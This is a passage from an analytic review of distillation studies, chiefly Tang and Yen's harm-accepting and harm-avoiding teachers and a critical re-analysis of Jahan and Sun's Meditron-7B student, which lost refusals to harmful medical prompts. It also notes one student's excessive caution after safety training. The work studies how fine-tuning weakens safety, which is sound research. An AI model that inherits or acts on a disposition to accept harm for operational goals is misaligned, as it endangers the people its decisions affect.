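Llama's students kept nearly all their refusals until the teacher had lost almost all of its own, whereas Qwen's lost them steadily. With 100 prompts, the 95% interval is 17.5% to 34.3% for the Llama student at 25%, and 49.7% to 69.4% for the Qwen student at 60%. Both intervals are far from the rates for students of normal teachers. The paper gives no intervals for the ratios, but sampling error in the students' rates alone would put Llama's 0.25 between 0.15 and 0.34, and Qwen's 0.61 between about 0.5 and 0.7. Each student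 also comes from a single training run, which adds an unknown amount of error.

Students of the normal teachers barely changed, unlike many of the models that lost refusals in other benign fine-tuning experiments. They were training on text their own starting model had written, so they had little to learn. This suggests a rival explanation for the other rows. A weakened teacher writes text that is less like the student's own, and fitting it takes larger weight changes, which could damage refusals even if the text carries nothing specific about refusing. Training students on teachers altered in some unrelated way would test this, and Konig and colleagues list that as future work. Until someone runs that test, some of what the ratio measures as inheritance may be general damage.

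### Correct answers from cautious and reckless teachers

The hospital supplier's procedure most resembles the one in Tang and Yen's *Imprinting* (2026). They used the same 22 short scenarios to train one version of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people for the sake of an operational goal, and another to avoid that risk. Both versions and the untouched model then answered science and engineering questions step by step. They kept 6,943 questions that every version could answer correctly, and trained each student on one teacher's correct answers. This was black-box distillation because the students received only text, which contained no harmful requests or refusals. The students were Qwen2.5-7B, an older relative of the teacher, and Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B, which come from other developers.

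The study tested decisions with ManagerBench, in which a model runs an operation and must choose between its goal and people's safety. Harm avoidance is the share of scenarios in which the model chooses safety. The study measured refusals separately, on SORRY-Bench and other tests. The columns below show the starting model's result, then the result for each teacher.

| Model and measure | Starting model | Untouched teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
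|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm avoidance: teacher itself | – | 51% | 25% | 56% |
| Harm avoidance: Qwen2.5 student | 35% | 46% | 31% | 59% |
| Harm avoidance: Ministral student | 14% | 25% | 19% | 34% |
| Harm avoidance: Granite student | 24% | 45% | 28% | 52% |
| Unsafe answers: teacher itself | – | 29% | 31% | 31% |
| Unsafe answers: Qwen2.5 student | 34% | 49% | 42% | 41% |
| Unsafe answers: Ministral student | 68% | 58% | 61% | 55% |
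| Unsafe answers: Granite student | 33% | 25% | 22% | 23% |

In all nine cases, the student's harm avoidance moved from its starting rate towards its teacher's, and in two cases it went slightly past. Two students of the harm-accepting teacher became more cautious because they had started less cautious than their teacher. With two further training runs for Qwen2.5 and Granite, the gap between students of the two specially trained teachers ranged from 16.7 to 27.7 points.

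A second family of teachers, built on Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, had less influence. The same gap was 14 points for Qwen2.5, 6 for Ministral and less than 1 for Granite. Ministral comes from the same developer as these teachers, yet its gap was smaller than Qwen2.5's. Tang and Yen did not isolate the reason.

In correct solutions to physics problems, the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding Qwen3 teachers would have chosen a different next token, given the same preceding text, at only about 2% of positions, often at common words or formatting marks. When Tang and Yen left those positions out of the training loss, the gap fell from 28 to 20 points for Qwen2.5 and from 23 to 10 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen positions had no such effect.

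They also tried having another model rewrite the answers before training. In every combination of rewriter and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's student remained the more cautious of the two. But the rewriter could add its own bias. After Ministral, the least cautious starting model, rewrote the answers, Qwen2.5 students of all three teachers were 10 to 27 points less cautious than their starting model.

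### Why refusals did not follow the teacher

Qwen2.5 refused fewer harmful requests after distillation from each of the Qwen3 teachers. Its unsafe-answer rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 34% to between 41% and 49%, while the teachers' own rates were about 30%. Nobody had trained either model to refuse less. The student of the harm-avoiding teacher became far more careful in its management decisions but also more willing to answer harmful requests.

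Granite and Ministral became safer, but it is doubtful that Granite did so by inheriting refusals from a teacher that refuses more often. Its rate of unsafe answers fell just as much, from 33% to 25%, under the untouched Mistral teacher, which itself gave unsafe answers to 54% of the prompts. Ministral improved under the Qwen3 teachers but not reliably under the Mistral ones, so it may have inherited some refusals. Within each family, the teachers' refusal rates were too similar to show whether students inherit refusals, and comparing the families gives inconsistent results.

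A student can pick up a disposition that slightly alters the wording of its teacher's ordinary answers. A normal teacher's tendency to refuse may leave little trace in its answers to exam questions, so the student can end up refusing more or less often, as in other benign fine-tuning. Konig and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because their teachers' activations were altered during the harmless answers too, and each student started from the same weights as its teacher.

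Later safety training also affected refusals and harm avoidance separately. Tang and Yen gave Qwen2.5 and Granite students preference training on 5,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. For students of the untouched Qwen3 teacher, this reduced unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench from 49% to 31% for Qwen2.5 and from 25% to 10% for Granite. It also raised harm avoidance, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still scored lower than students of the untouched teacher, by 13 points for Qwen2.5 (down from 15) and 7 for Granite (down from 17). Granite also became less willing to accept property damage when no person was at risk, a sign of excessive caution. Preference training on management scenarios raised harm avoidance but left refusals almost unchanged.

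Plain fine-tuning on 5,000 safety answers from the same dataset made all four students less safe. They then gave unsafe answers to between 77% and 81% of SORRY-Bench prompts, and their exam scores also fell. A developer therefore can't assume that data meant for safety training will make a student safer.

### Choosing a teacher

A supplier who compared Tang and Yen's teachers only on refusals would have found almost no difference between them. Checking answers against an answer key wouldn't have helped either, because every answer was correct. Suppliers need to test candidate teachers on the kinds of decisions the finished product will influence. For a triage assistant, this might mean scenarios where a shorter queue conflicts with a patient's safety. A model with deliberately weakened refusals is a poor choice of teacher even for harmless exam answers, particularly if the student shares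 its starting weights. If the dataset already contains unsuitable answers, replacing some of them can help. Replacing half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the untouched teacher's raised Qwen2.5's harm avoidance from 31% to 47%.

A student still needs to be tested even when its teacher is cautious, as Qwen2.5's lost refusals show. None of these experiments used a medical dataset. Tang and Yen's science questions are a reasonable stand-in for medical exam questions, but consultations and clinical notes contain advice about risk, referral and treatment, which may give a teacher's disposition more chances to show in its wording. Nobody has measured this.

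## The Meditron-7B experiment and how firm its numbers are

Jahan and Sun used medical data, and their experiment seems to be the only one so far that tests a medical teacher, its black-box student and the student's starting model on the same harmful requests. They also propose DistillGuard++, a detector meant to identify students that no longer refuse such requests.

### Building the student

The researchers took 48,000 questions from four public datasets: MedQA and MedMCQA (exam questions), PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts), and EMRQA (questions about patient records). They sent every question to Meditron-7B, with random sampling switched off, and recorded the answers verbatim. Then they picked 25,000 question-and-answer pairs at random as training data. They don't mention checking the answers against the answer keys, so the student probably learned from Meditron's mistakes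 as well as its correct answers. They also describe the training answers as free of refusals, but don't report counting any.

The student started as LLaMA-3 8B and was trained with LoRA at rank 8 in the attention and feed-forward layers. Training took three passes through the data in batches of 16, about 4,700 updates in total, and ran for 16 hours on one A100 graphics card.

The stated cost is about $12, "based on commercial API pricing". The queries used 27.83 million tokens, or roughly 580 per question. It isn't clear whether the $12 covers the queries, the graphics card or both. If it covers only the card, the rate is 75 cents an hour. The exact figure matters little, since a small company or a hobbyist could afford even ten times as much.

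### Fifty harmful prompts

To test safety, Jahan and Sun wrote 50 harmful prompts in ten categories: drug misuse, unproven treatments, self-harm, bypassing medical safeguards, dangerous alternative medicine, malicious misdiagnosis, unsafe do-it-yourself procedures, exploiting vulnerable people, bioterrorism, and legal and ethical violations. All three models answered all 50. The judge model was Llama Guard (apparently the third version, with 8 billion parameters), which Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe. A larger test used 5,000 prompts written by another language model.

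| Measure | Teacher | Starting model | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to 50 handwritten prompts | 33 (66%) | 23 (46%) | 43 (86%) |
| Wilson 95% interval for that rate | 52–78% | 33–60% | 74–93% |
| Unsafe answers to 5,000 generated prompts | 48.88% | 47.66% | 65.28% |

The experiment also included an adaptive attack, which drew unsafe answers from the student in all 100 cases tried, but the paper reports no comparison rates for the teacher or the starting model.

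The paper gives no intervals, so those in the table are calculated from its counts. A Wilson interval is the range of true rates that would be reasonably compatible with the observed count if the prompts were a random sample. With 50 prompts the intervals are wide, and the student's overlaps slightly with the teacher's. Because both models answered the same prompts, a prompt-by-prompt comparison, which Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, is a better way to tell them apart than checking whether the intervals overlap, which ignores the pairing.

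Jahan and Sun don't publish the individual verdicts, but they do report how often each pair of models received different ones: 10 times for the student and the teacher, 22 for the student and the starting model, and 16 for the teacher and the starting model. Together with the totals, these counts determine how the disagreements split. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the student was unsafe, and c the number on which only the teacher was. Then

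b + c = 10 and b − c = 43 − 33 = 10

so b = 10 and c = 0. The same arithmetic gives the other two rows below.

| Pair | Only the first unsafe | Only the second unsafe | Gap in points (95% interval) | Exact McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student and teacher | 10 | 0 | 20 (9–31) | 0.002 |
| Student and starting model | 21 | 1 | 40 (25–55) | 0.00001 |
| Teacher and starting model | 13 | 3 | 20 (5–35) | 0.02 |

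McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which two models disagree, and calculates the probability that a fair coin would split them at least this unevenly. Ten tosses all land the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002. Chance variation among prompts is therefore a poor explanation for the student's extra unsafe answers. The comparison with the starting model is the firmest of the three, and the one that isolates what the training changed. The intervals for the gaps use Miller's formula for paired scores, which is only approximate with so few prompts.

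The three splits can be combined further, because only one set of joint verdicts fits them all:

| Verdicts on the teacher and the starting model | Prompts | Student unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both unsafe | 20 | 20 |
| Only the teacher unsafe | 13 | 13 |
| Only the starting model unsafe | 3 | 2 |
| Both safe | 14 | 8 |

On the 16 prompts where the teacher and the starting model differed, the student's verdict matched the teacher's 14 times. Jahan and Sun conclude that the student diverges more from both models than they do from each other. This is true for the starting model, but the student disagreed with the teacher on only 10 prompts, fewer than the 16 on which the teacher and the starting model differed. The match with the teacher is weaker evidence of inheritance than it appears, because a student that gives unsafe answers to nearly everything will agree with its teacher wherever the teacher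 is unsafe, whether or not it learned this from the teacher. On eight other prompts, the student was unsafe although both other models were safe.

Two researchers wrote the 50 prompts, and they don't say how they chose the wording or whether they tried drafts on any of the models first. All these calculations nonetheless treat the prompts as a random sample from a larger population of harmful medical requests. Another set could give quite different rates, as different benchmarks did for Budathoki and colleagues' Gemma student. The p-values also don't account for variation between training runs, because the main comparison involves only one student.

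The results by category are too unreliable to use. Jahan and Sun report that the student's unsafe-answer rate was between 80% and 94% in every category, but the caption of their chart gives 100% for drug misuse and unproven treatments. If each category has five prompts, its rate can only be a multiple of 20%, and a rate of 94% would require at least 16 prompts.

### Five thousand paraphrases

The larger test should have helped with the shortage of prompts. Vicuna-13B, an older open-weight chat model, reworded each seed prompt about 100 times. Llama Guard and LLaMA-3-8B then screened the results, and a prompt stayed in if either model classified it as harmful or likely to enable harm.

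The student was again the least safe, by about 16 points over the teacher and 18 over the starting model. The gap to the starting model is less than half of what it was on the handwritten prompts. The teacher was 20 points worse than the starting model on the handwritten prompts but only 1.2 points worse here, and 1.2 points would be within sampling error even for 5,000 unrelated prompts. Jahan and Sun don't comment on this change. The rewording may have blunted some requests, or the filter may have kept more versions of some seeds than of others. The second set still supports the claim that the student is less safe than both of the other models, but it gives little support to the claim that the teacher is less safe than the starting model.

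Five thousand prompts sound like a lot, and if they were independent, the student's rate would be accurate to about 1.3 points either way. But a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next, so each rewording adds less information than a fresh prompt would. Miller gives a standard error for questions that come in related groups. When the groups are of equal size, it reduces to approximately

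SE_grouped ≈ SE × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where SE is the ordinary standard error, m is the number of prompts per group, and ρ is the correlation between verdicts within a group. With 50 seeds and m = 100, a modest ρ of 0.3 would widen the student's margin from 1.3 points to about 7. If every version of a request got the same verdict (ρ = 1), the margin would be 13 points, exactly what 50 separate prompts would give. On one real reading test, Miller found that allowing for the groups tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with the same problem by resampling whole questions together with all their paraphrases.

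If the two rates are treated as unrelated, the 18-point gap between the student and the starting model would exceed its margin of error at ρ = 0.3 (about 11 points) but not at ρ = 1 (about 19 points). Comparing the models seed by seed would probably narrow both margins, but Jahan and Sun haven't published the data needed to do that.

The number of seeds is a guess. Fifty seeds with 100 rewordings each make exactly 5,000 prompts, but that would have left the filter nothing to remove, and the researchers describe screening tens of thousands of candidates. They may have used more seeds, which would improve precision, or more rewordings of each seed, which would improve it much less.

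Llama Guard both helped to choose the prompts and graded the answers, so the prompts probably lean towards kinds of harm that it detects. The grading rule isn't quite clear. The methods describe a safe-or-unsafe label from Llama Guard, with the second model's judgments recorded as well, but the results count an answer as unsafe if it was "flagged as harmful or executable", which may mean that a flag from either model was enough.

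### What one judge can get wrong

Every safety figure in the paper depends on Llama Guard, and Jahan and Sun report no human check of its labels. Other researchers have checked the same classifier, with mixed results.

The most reassuring check comes from *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), where Llama Guard 3 agreed with two human raters on 94.8% of 97 answers. All five of its errors went the same way: it flagged answers that both raters considered safe. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found a similar lean. They applied eight evaluation methods to the same answers from two Llama chat models under attack, and one of the researchers labelled 1,040 of the answers by hand. Of the 48 that she labelled as harmful, Llama Guard 3 missed only 3, but it also flagged 20 others. (Their prompt for the classifier left out its usual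 list of hazard categories, which may have cost it some accuracy.)

The 20 false alarms are a large share of the 65 flagged answers mostly because those two models rarely did anything harmful. They are only 2% of the harmless answers. If the classifier made errors at the same rates on Jahan and Sun's answers, the corrected figures would be about 92% for the student, 70% for the teacher and 48% for the starting model, and the gaps would be slightly wider than reported.

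The weak point is the assumption that the classifier makes errors at the same rate on every model's answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judge models, including Llama Guard 3, with more than 6,000 human labels and found that accuracy varied with the model under test, the attack and the subject. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance, but the researchers had kept only answers that another automatic judge had already called harmful, and then balanced the sample between truly harmful and harmless ones. Accuracy would be higher on an ordinary test set, because this selection removes nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The variation between models is more relevant here, because a measured difference between two models may partly reflect a difference in the judge's accuracy on their answers.

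Wan and colleagues show how the choice of grader can reverse a conclusion. Their human labels put the two Llama models almost level, at 4.2% and 5.0%. The classifier from the HarmBench benchmark put them at 4.4% and 1.9%, because it missed many of the second model's harmful answers about misinformation. OpenAI's moderation service put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, because it flagged the second model's refusals for mentioning bombs.

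Llama Guard's errors could fully explain the ten-answer gap between student and teacher only if it wrongly flagged ten more of the student's answers than of the teacher's. The gap between the student and the starting model would require twenty more. The error rates in the first two checks suggest only two or three errors per model, so this seems unlikely unless something about the student's answers specifically triggers the classifier.

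Medical content might do that, because one of Llama Guard's hazard categories is specialised advice, which Jahan and Sun describe as covering actionable instructions for dangerous, medical, chemical or technical procedures. A model trained on 25,000 medical answers may well produce more text of that kind, some of it harmless. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested a smaller Llama Guard 3, with 1 billion parameters, as a filter on medical questions. It blocked over 98% of the harmful questions but also 6.4% of the benign clinical ones, compared with 1.3% for Google's ShieldGemma. The figure doesn't carry over directly, because that test used questions rather than answers and a different size of model, but it does suggest that Llama Guard flags harmless medical text more often than it needs to.

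Adding a second automatic judge would be of limited help, because in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong according to the human labels. A couple of clinicians could instead read all the answers from the handwritten test in a day, since there are only 150.

### The teacher's refusals

Besides the unsafe-answer rate, Jahan and Sun report a refusal failure rate, the share of prompts that a model answers substantively instead of abstaining. It was 94% for the student, 78% for the starting model and 14% for the teacher.

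The teacher's figure is hard to reconcile with the rest. Fourteen percent of 50 is 7, so Meditron-7B supposedly abstained on 43 prompts. Yet Llama Guard labelled 33 of its answers unsafe, so at least 26 must have been counted as both abstentions and unsafe.

That isn't quite impossible, because someone might count a warning as an abstention even if it also contains something Llama Guard flags. The teacher's answers that Jahan and Sun print are mostly warnings or general remarks, with few outright refusals. The table could also contain a mistake, with 14% being the share of prompts the teacher refused. Its failure rate would then be 86%, which is easily consistent with 66% unsafe answers. The mistake would have to be in the teacher's entry alone, because a student that refused 94% of the prompts could hardly have given unsafe answers to 86% of them.

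If Meditron-7B abstained 43 times, it was a cautious model whose student lost its caution, but if it abstained only 7 times, it seldom refused anything, and it is doubtful that it had been safety-tuned at all. The first reading is hard to reconcile with the 66% figure. Jahan and Sun write that the teacher consistently refuses certain tasks that the student performs, but their own judge rated the teacher's answers to two thirds of the prompts as unsafe.

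### The hazard table

An appendix breaks down the unsafe answers to the 5,000 generated prompts by Llama Guard's hazard categories. Its percentages are wrong because the table's totals count safe answers instead of unsafe ones. The totals are 2,556 for the teacher, 1,736 for the student and 2,617 for the starting model. The student's unsafe rate of 65.28% means that 3,264 of its 5,000 answers were unsafe, which leaves 1,736 safe ones.

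The error matters most for specialised advice, which has its own table in the paper. Jahan and Sun report that this category makes up 64.4% of the student's unsafe answers, and conclude that the fine-tuning disproportionately increased harmful step-by-step instructions. But 64.4% is the student's 1,685 such answers divided by 2,617, the starting model's number of safe answers. The starting model's own figure, 36.4%, comes from dividing by the teacher's number of safe answers. Dividing by each model's own number of unsafe answers gives different shares.

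| Specialised advice | Teacher | Starting model | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in this category | 1,214 | 930 | 1,685 |
| All unsafe answers | 2,444 | 2,383 | 3,264 |
| Share of unsafe answers, as reported | 47.5% | 36.4% | 64.4% |
| Share of unsafe answers, recalculated | 49.7% | 39.0% | 51.6% |
| Share of all 5,000 answers | 24.3% | 18.6% | 33.7% |

The student's unsafe answers are about as concentrated in specialised advice as the teacher's, but there is still a real shift from the starting model. The student received 1,101 more hazard labels than the starting model, 755 of them for specialised advice. Some of that increase could come from a classifier that flags medical instructions simply for being medical. But labels for self-harm also rose from 270 to 403, and labels for weapons of mass harm rose from 103 to 173. Those increases are much harder to attribute to medical detail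 in the answers.

The counts don't add up either. Llama Guard gives each unsafe answer at least one category, so there should be at least as many labels as unsafe answers. The student has 3,263 labels for 3,264 unsafe answers, only one short. The teacher has 2,667 for 2,444, which is possible if some answers got two labels. The starting model has 2,162 for 2,383, so at least 221 labels are missing. The teacher's surplus of 223 is close to that shortfall, so perhaps some of the starting model's answers ended up in the teacher's column. If the labels are right and the rates wrong, the teacher's unsafe-answer rate would be about 53% and the starting model's about 43%, which is closer to the pattern on the handwritten prompts. This explanation is speculative, but the mismatch is another reason not to rely on the near-tie between those two models. The student's rate would still be well above both.

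### More data and different data

Jahan and Sun also trained students on different amounts of Meditron's output. The student trained on 5,000 examples gave unsafe answers to 76% of the handwritten prompts, and the one trained on 10,000 did so for 86%. The entry for 25,000 is blank, although the student in the main experiment trained on that many examples and also reached 86%. Jahan and Sun conclude that more data improves imitation and worsens safety.

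The evidence for the second half of that claim is a difference of five prompts, since 76% is 38 unsafe answers out of 50 and 86% is 43. Even if the two students disagreed on only those five prompts, the exact McNemar p would be 0.06. The unsafe rate apparently did not change between 10,000 and 25,000 examples.

Another comparison varied the source of the questions. A student trained on 1,000 PubMedQA examples gave 34 unsafe answers (68%), and one trained on more than 20,000 MedQA examples gave 42 (84%). The researchers attribute the difference to the kind of data, but the second set was over twenty times larger, and size alone could explain it. Ordered by number of training examples, regardless of source, the students gave 34, 38, 43, 42 and 43 unsafe answers, against 23 for the starting model. On that reading, about half of the damage is present after 1,000 examples and nearly all of it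 after 10,000. Qi and colleagues also saw an early rise followed by a plateau within single training runs. The pattern here is only suggestive, because each point is one student tested on 50 prompts. Still, the result at 1,000 examples gives suppliers reason not to assume that a small dataset is safe.

To test whether the results depend on luck in training, Jahan and Sun repeated the 25,000-example run with different random seeds. They write that safety failures persist across these runs, but they report only measures of text similarity for them, not unsafe-answer rates. Similar texts aren't necessarily equally safe, and repeated runs can differ a great deal, as Dang and colleagues' did.

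The repeats weaken the claim that more data improved imitation. BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, rose by 0.0047 between 5,000 and 25,000 examples, only slightly more than its standard deviation between seeds (0.0045). Two other measures rose by less than their own standard deviations, and a fourth rose and then fell slightly.

### Did the student copy the teacher's ability?

The paper's central claim is that medical skill transferred but safety didn't. The evidence that skill transferred is a set of similarity scores between the models' answers to harmless medical questions held back from training (300 according to the set-up description, 1,000 according to the results). BERTScore matches the words of two texts by how close they are in meaning, cosine similarity compares one vector for each whole answer, and token overlap measures how many words or word pieces two answers share.

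| Pair | BERTScore | Cosine similarity | Token overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student and teacher | 0.4158 | 0.3480 | 0.0412 |
| Starting model and teacher | 0.4951 | 0.3204 | not reported |
| Student and starting model | 0.5411 | 0.5093 | 0.2143 |

Training on 25,000 of the teacher's answers lowered the student's similarity to the teacher by BERTScore and slightly raised it by cosine similarity. Neither result suggests that the student successfully copied the teacher, and it remained closest to the model it started from. Jahan and Sun acknowledge this when they present the scores, calling the student's similarity to the teacher moderate. In their discussion, however, they claim high similarity to the teacher, citing a BERTScore of 0.5411, a cosine similarity of 0.5093 and a token overlap of 0.2143, which are the student's scores against its starting model.

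The experiments on dataset size may have the same problem. In those experiments, the student trained on 25,000 examples has a BERTScore of 0.5413. That is almost exactly its similarity to the starting model in the table above, where its similarity to the teacher is 0.4158. If the dataset-size scores do measure similarity to the starting model, they don't show how well the student imitates the teacher.

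The 4% token overlap is also strange because the student learned to predict its teacher's text well in training. By the end, its loss was 0.1465 per token, so it typically gave the right next token a probability of e^(−0.1465), or about 0.86. Such a model should produce something recognisably similar to its teacher's text when it gets new questions from the same datasets. The student may have memorised the training answers over three passes, or the test may have presented the questions in a different format. Jahan and Sun print no harmless answers from either model, so readers can't check either explanation.

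Even a high similarity score wouldn't show medical ability, because two answers can share nearly all their words and recommend different drugs. MedQA's questions come with an answer key, and the researchers had 23,000 unused questions from the four datasets, so they could easily have measured accuracy for all three models, but they don't report it. The student may have gained medical knowledge, gained nothing, or got worse, as Guo and colleagues' models did under full fine-tuning.

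The student's rate of unsafe answers rose after it trained on harmless medical text, whether or not it succeeded in copying the teacher's medical skill. But showing that distillation produces a skilled medical model without safety restraints would also require evidence that the student gained that skill, which the paper doesn't provide.

### Review and replication

The paper uses the template of *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, a peer-reviewed journal, with the volume and identifier not filled in. Using the template is not evidence that the journal accepted the paper. No peer-reviewed version, correction or reply to criticism seems to have appeared.

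Jahan and Sun's experiment does not seem to have been replicated. Among the controlled distillation studies, the closest is the one by Budathoki and colleagues. Its results point in the same direction, but it used general instructions, and they list training on specialised subjects as an open question. A replication would be cheap if Jahan and Sun's cost estimate is roughly right. Training several students from different seeds, measuring each one's accuracy, and having people label their answers to the same 50 prompts would resolve most of the doubts about the student. The doubts about the teacher would be even easier to resolve, because releasing Meditron's 50 existing answers would show whether it refused 43 prompts or 7.

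## Teacher, starting model or fine-tuning: what caused the change

On the 50 handwritten prompts, Jahan and Sun's student gave 20 more unsafe answers than the model it started from. They argue that distillation failed to pass on a safe teacher's refusals, which assumes that the teacher had safety tuning. But the student may have started as a base model that often failed to answer questions properly, and become more dangerous by learning to answer them. The teacher may also have hardly mattered, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals whoever wrote the training answers.

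### Meditron-7B had no safety tuning

The released Meditron-7B was neither instruction-tuned nor safety-aligned, although Jahan and Sun call it instruction-tuned and assume that it is safety-aligned. According to *MEDITRON-70B* (Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues, 2023), its developers started from Llama-2-7B, a base model, and continued its pretraining on about 48 billion tokens. Apart from 1% of general text, these came from medical papers, abstracts and clinical guidelines. The developers didn't use the safety-tuned chat version of Llama-2, which Meta had also released. EPFL, the Swiss university behind Meditron-7B, describes it in the *Model Card for Meditron-7B-v1.0* as a foundation model "without finetuning or instruction-tuning".

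EPFL, which developed the model, advises against using it directly in production or for any work that may affect people. It also recommends against medical deployment without extensive further alignment and testing, including randomised controlled trials.

Jahan and Sun might have used another version of Meditron-7B. Hernández Cano and colleagues also released models fine-tuned on medical exam datasets, but that training wouldn't have taught a model to refuse. Someone else's chat version could have had safety tuning, but Jahan and Sun don't mention one, and they cite the original paper. A hidden filter is also unlikely, because anyone can download Meditron-7B, and Jahan and Sun write that they limited their own query rate to simulate a commercial service.

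Yet most of the teacher's answers that Jahan and Sun print are warnings, which seems odd for a model without safety tuning. Ordinary medical text may explain some of this, since a guideline that mentions a dangerous dose usually mentions the danger too. The prompt can also make a base model behave cautiously. Hernández Cano and colleagues put doctors' questions to Meditron-70B, the larger version, which was also untuned, after a message telling it to be safe and a sample exchange about an infection. When asked about self-harm, it discouraged the user and recommended professional help, and a reviewing doctor found the replies reasonable. Llama-2-70B, which lacks the medical training, also withheld harmful instructions on those questions when given the same message and example. So a few cautious answers don't show that a model has had safety tuning. Jahan and Sun don't report what instructions,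 if any, came before their prompts.

A separate test of Meditron-70B gives little reason to think that medical pretraining made it safe. In *Ensuring Safety and Trust*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) used a benchmark called MedGuard to give 11 models 1,000 multiple-choice questions on privacy, fairness, resistance to manipulation and similar matters. Meditron-70B scored 0.29 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and got every privacy question wrong. MedGuard doesn't measure refusals, and a model that follows multiple-choice instructions poorly will score badly for that reason alone. The two models differ in generation and instruction tuning as well as medical training. Yang and colleagues suggest that medical models may have forgotten earlier safety training, but they also note that some may never have had any. The developers' description of Meditron supports the second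 possibility.

The experiment therefore can't show that a student lost its teacher's strong safety tuning. Jahan and Sun measured a 66% unsafe-answer rate for Meditron-7B, which is roughly what one might expect from an untuned model.

The teacher could still have made the student worse by passing on its own willingness to answer. On the handwritten prompts, the teacher gave unsafe answers 20 points more often than the starting model, so imitation might account for about half of the student's 40-point rise. But on the generated prompts, the teacher and the starting model were almost level, and the student was clearly worse than both. If those rates are right, copying the teacher's rate can't explain the student's result on the generated prompts.

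The form of Meditron's answers might also have caused damage. EPFL recommends either fine-tuning the model for question answering or putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Without either, its answers may run on into invented questions or repeat themselves. Jahan and Sun don't mention using worked examples or trimming the text. Without seeing the training data, nobody can tell whether the student learned from clear medical answers or from a lot of repetition.

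### Which LLaMA-3 the student started from

Meta released LLaMA-3 8B both as a base model and as an instruct model with safety tuning. Jahan and Sun write that they fine-tuned the "LLaMA-3 8B base model", which they elsewhere call "untuned". Taken literally, this means the base release. But researchers also use "base model" for whatever model they fine-tune, and Jahan and Sun use the term throughout for the student's starting point. They never mention the instruct release or a chat template, which also suggests but doesn't prove that they used the base release.

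The starting model's 46% unsafe-answer rate doesn't settle whether it was the instruct release. The rate looks high for an instruct model, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative, gave unsafe answers to only 6.2% of Guo and colleagues' prompts before they fine-tuned it. But the instruct release might well reach 46% if Jahan and Sun tested it on plain text. Zhao and colleagues found that without the template markers that follow the instruction, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused only 58.9% of harmful prompts and so failed to refuse about 41%.

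The refusal rate is more informative. Jahan and Sun report that the starting model answered 78% of the prompts substantively, so it abstained on only 22%, far below the 58.9% for the instruct model without those markers. The two studies used different prompts and may have counted refusals differently, but this gap and the name Jahan and Sun give the model together make the base release more likely. The exact name of the downloaded model would confirm which release they used.

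If the student started from the base release, neither it nor its teacher had any safety tuning to lose. The experiment then couldn't support the claim in the paper's title that distillation "breaks safety alignment". A supplier should still worry about the result, because the student would be a medical model that usually complies with harmful requests. But the remedy would be to train the model to refuse such requests, rather than to protect existing refusals.

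### Learning to answer

A base model can seem safer than it is because it is bad at answering. Given a harmful request, it may continue with a list of similar requests, drift into a general article on the subject, or repeat a phrase until it reaches the length limit. A judge model will usually label such text as safe, as Budathoki and colleagues' judge did with their altered LLaMA student. Training on thousands of medical questions and answers teaches a base model to stay on the subject and give the requested information, so its rate of unsafe answers can rise even if it refuses as often as before.

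Jahan and Sun's figures allow a rough estimate of how much each kind of change contributed. The unsafe-answer rate U is a product:

U = A × H

Here A is the share of harmful prompts that receive a substantive answer, and H is the share of those answers that the judge labels unsafe. A rises when a model refuses less often, and H rises when its answers become more harmful, including when they begin to address questions that earlier answers missed. A is 39/50 for the starting model and 47/50 for the student. H is 23/39 for the starting model and 43/47 for the student.

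| Response to the 50 prompts | Starting model | Student | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 11 | 3 | −8 |
| Answered substantively, judged safe | 16 | 4 | −12 |
| Answered substantively, judged unsafe | 23 | 43 | +20 |

If the student had abstained less but its answers had been unsafe only as often as the starting model's, its unsafe-answer rate would have been 0.94 × 0.59, or about 55%. If it had abstained as often as the starting model and only its answers had changed, the rate would have been 0.78 × 0.91, or about 71%. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from prompts that the starting model had answered in some way that Llama Guard did not classify as unsafe.

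This is more consistent with a base model learning to answer questions than with an instruct model losing its refusals. It doesn't prove it, because an instruct model could also move from vague answers to specific ones. The calculation also assumes that no answer counted as both an abstention and unsafe. The teacher's figures break that assumption unless they contain a mistake, so the same problem could affect the other two models. The 16 safe answers might also have been sensible medical advice instead of rambling. Reading them would settle this, but Jahan and Sun print none of the starting model's answers.

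The rise in unsafe answers was already visible after 1,000 examples, but this doesn't help to choose between the explanations. A base model can learn a question-and-answer format quickly, and fine-tuning can also weaken existing refusals early.

### Fine-tuning without a medical teacher

The finding that benign fine-tuning weakens refusals goes back to Qi, Zeng and colleagues' *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which both had extensive safety tuning, on ordinary instruction datasets including Alpaca and Dolly. They then tested the models on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories based on Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Both models became less safe, but the decline was much smaller than after training on deliberately harmful examples.

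Training on the Alpaca dataset, whose answers came from another model, was a form of black-box distillation, whereas employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly's answers by hand. Qi and colleagues name both as datasets that can weaken refusals, so it seems this can happen without a teacher model. The experiment can't show whether a teacher makes the loss worse, though, because the datasets also contain different questions and the researchers used a different system prompt with each, which changed the models' scores even before training.

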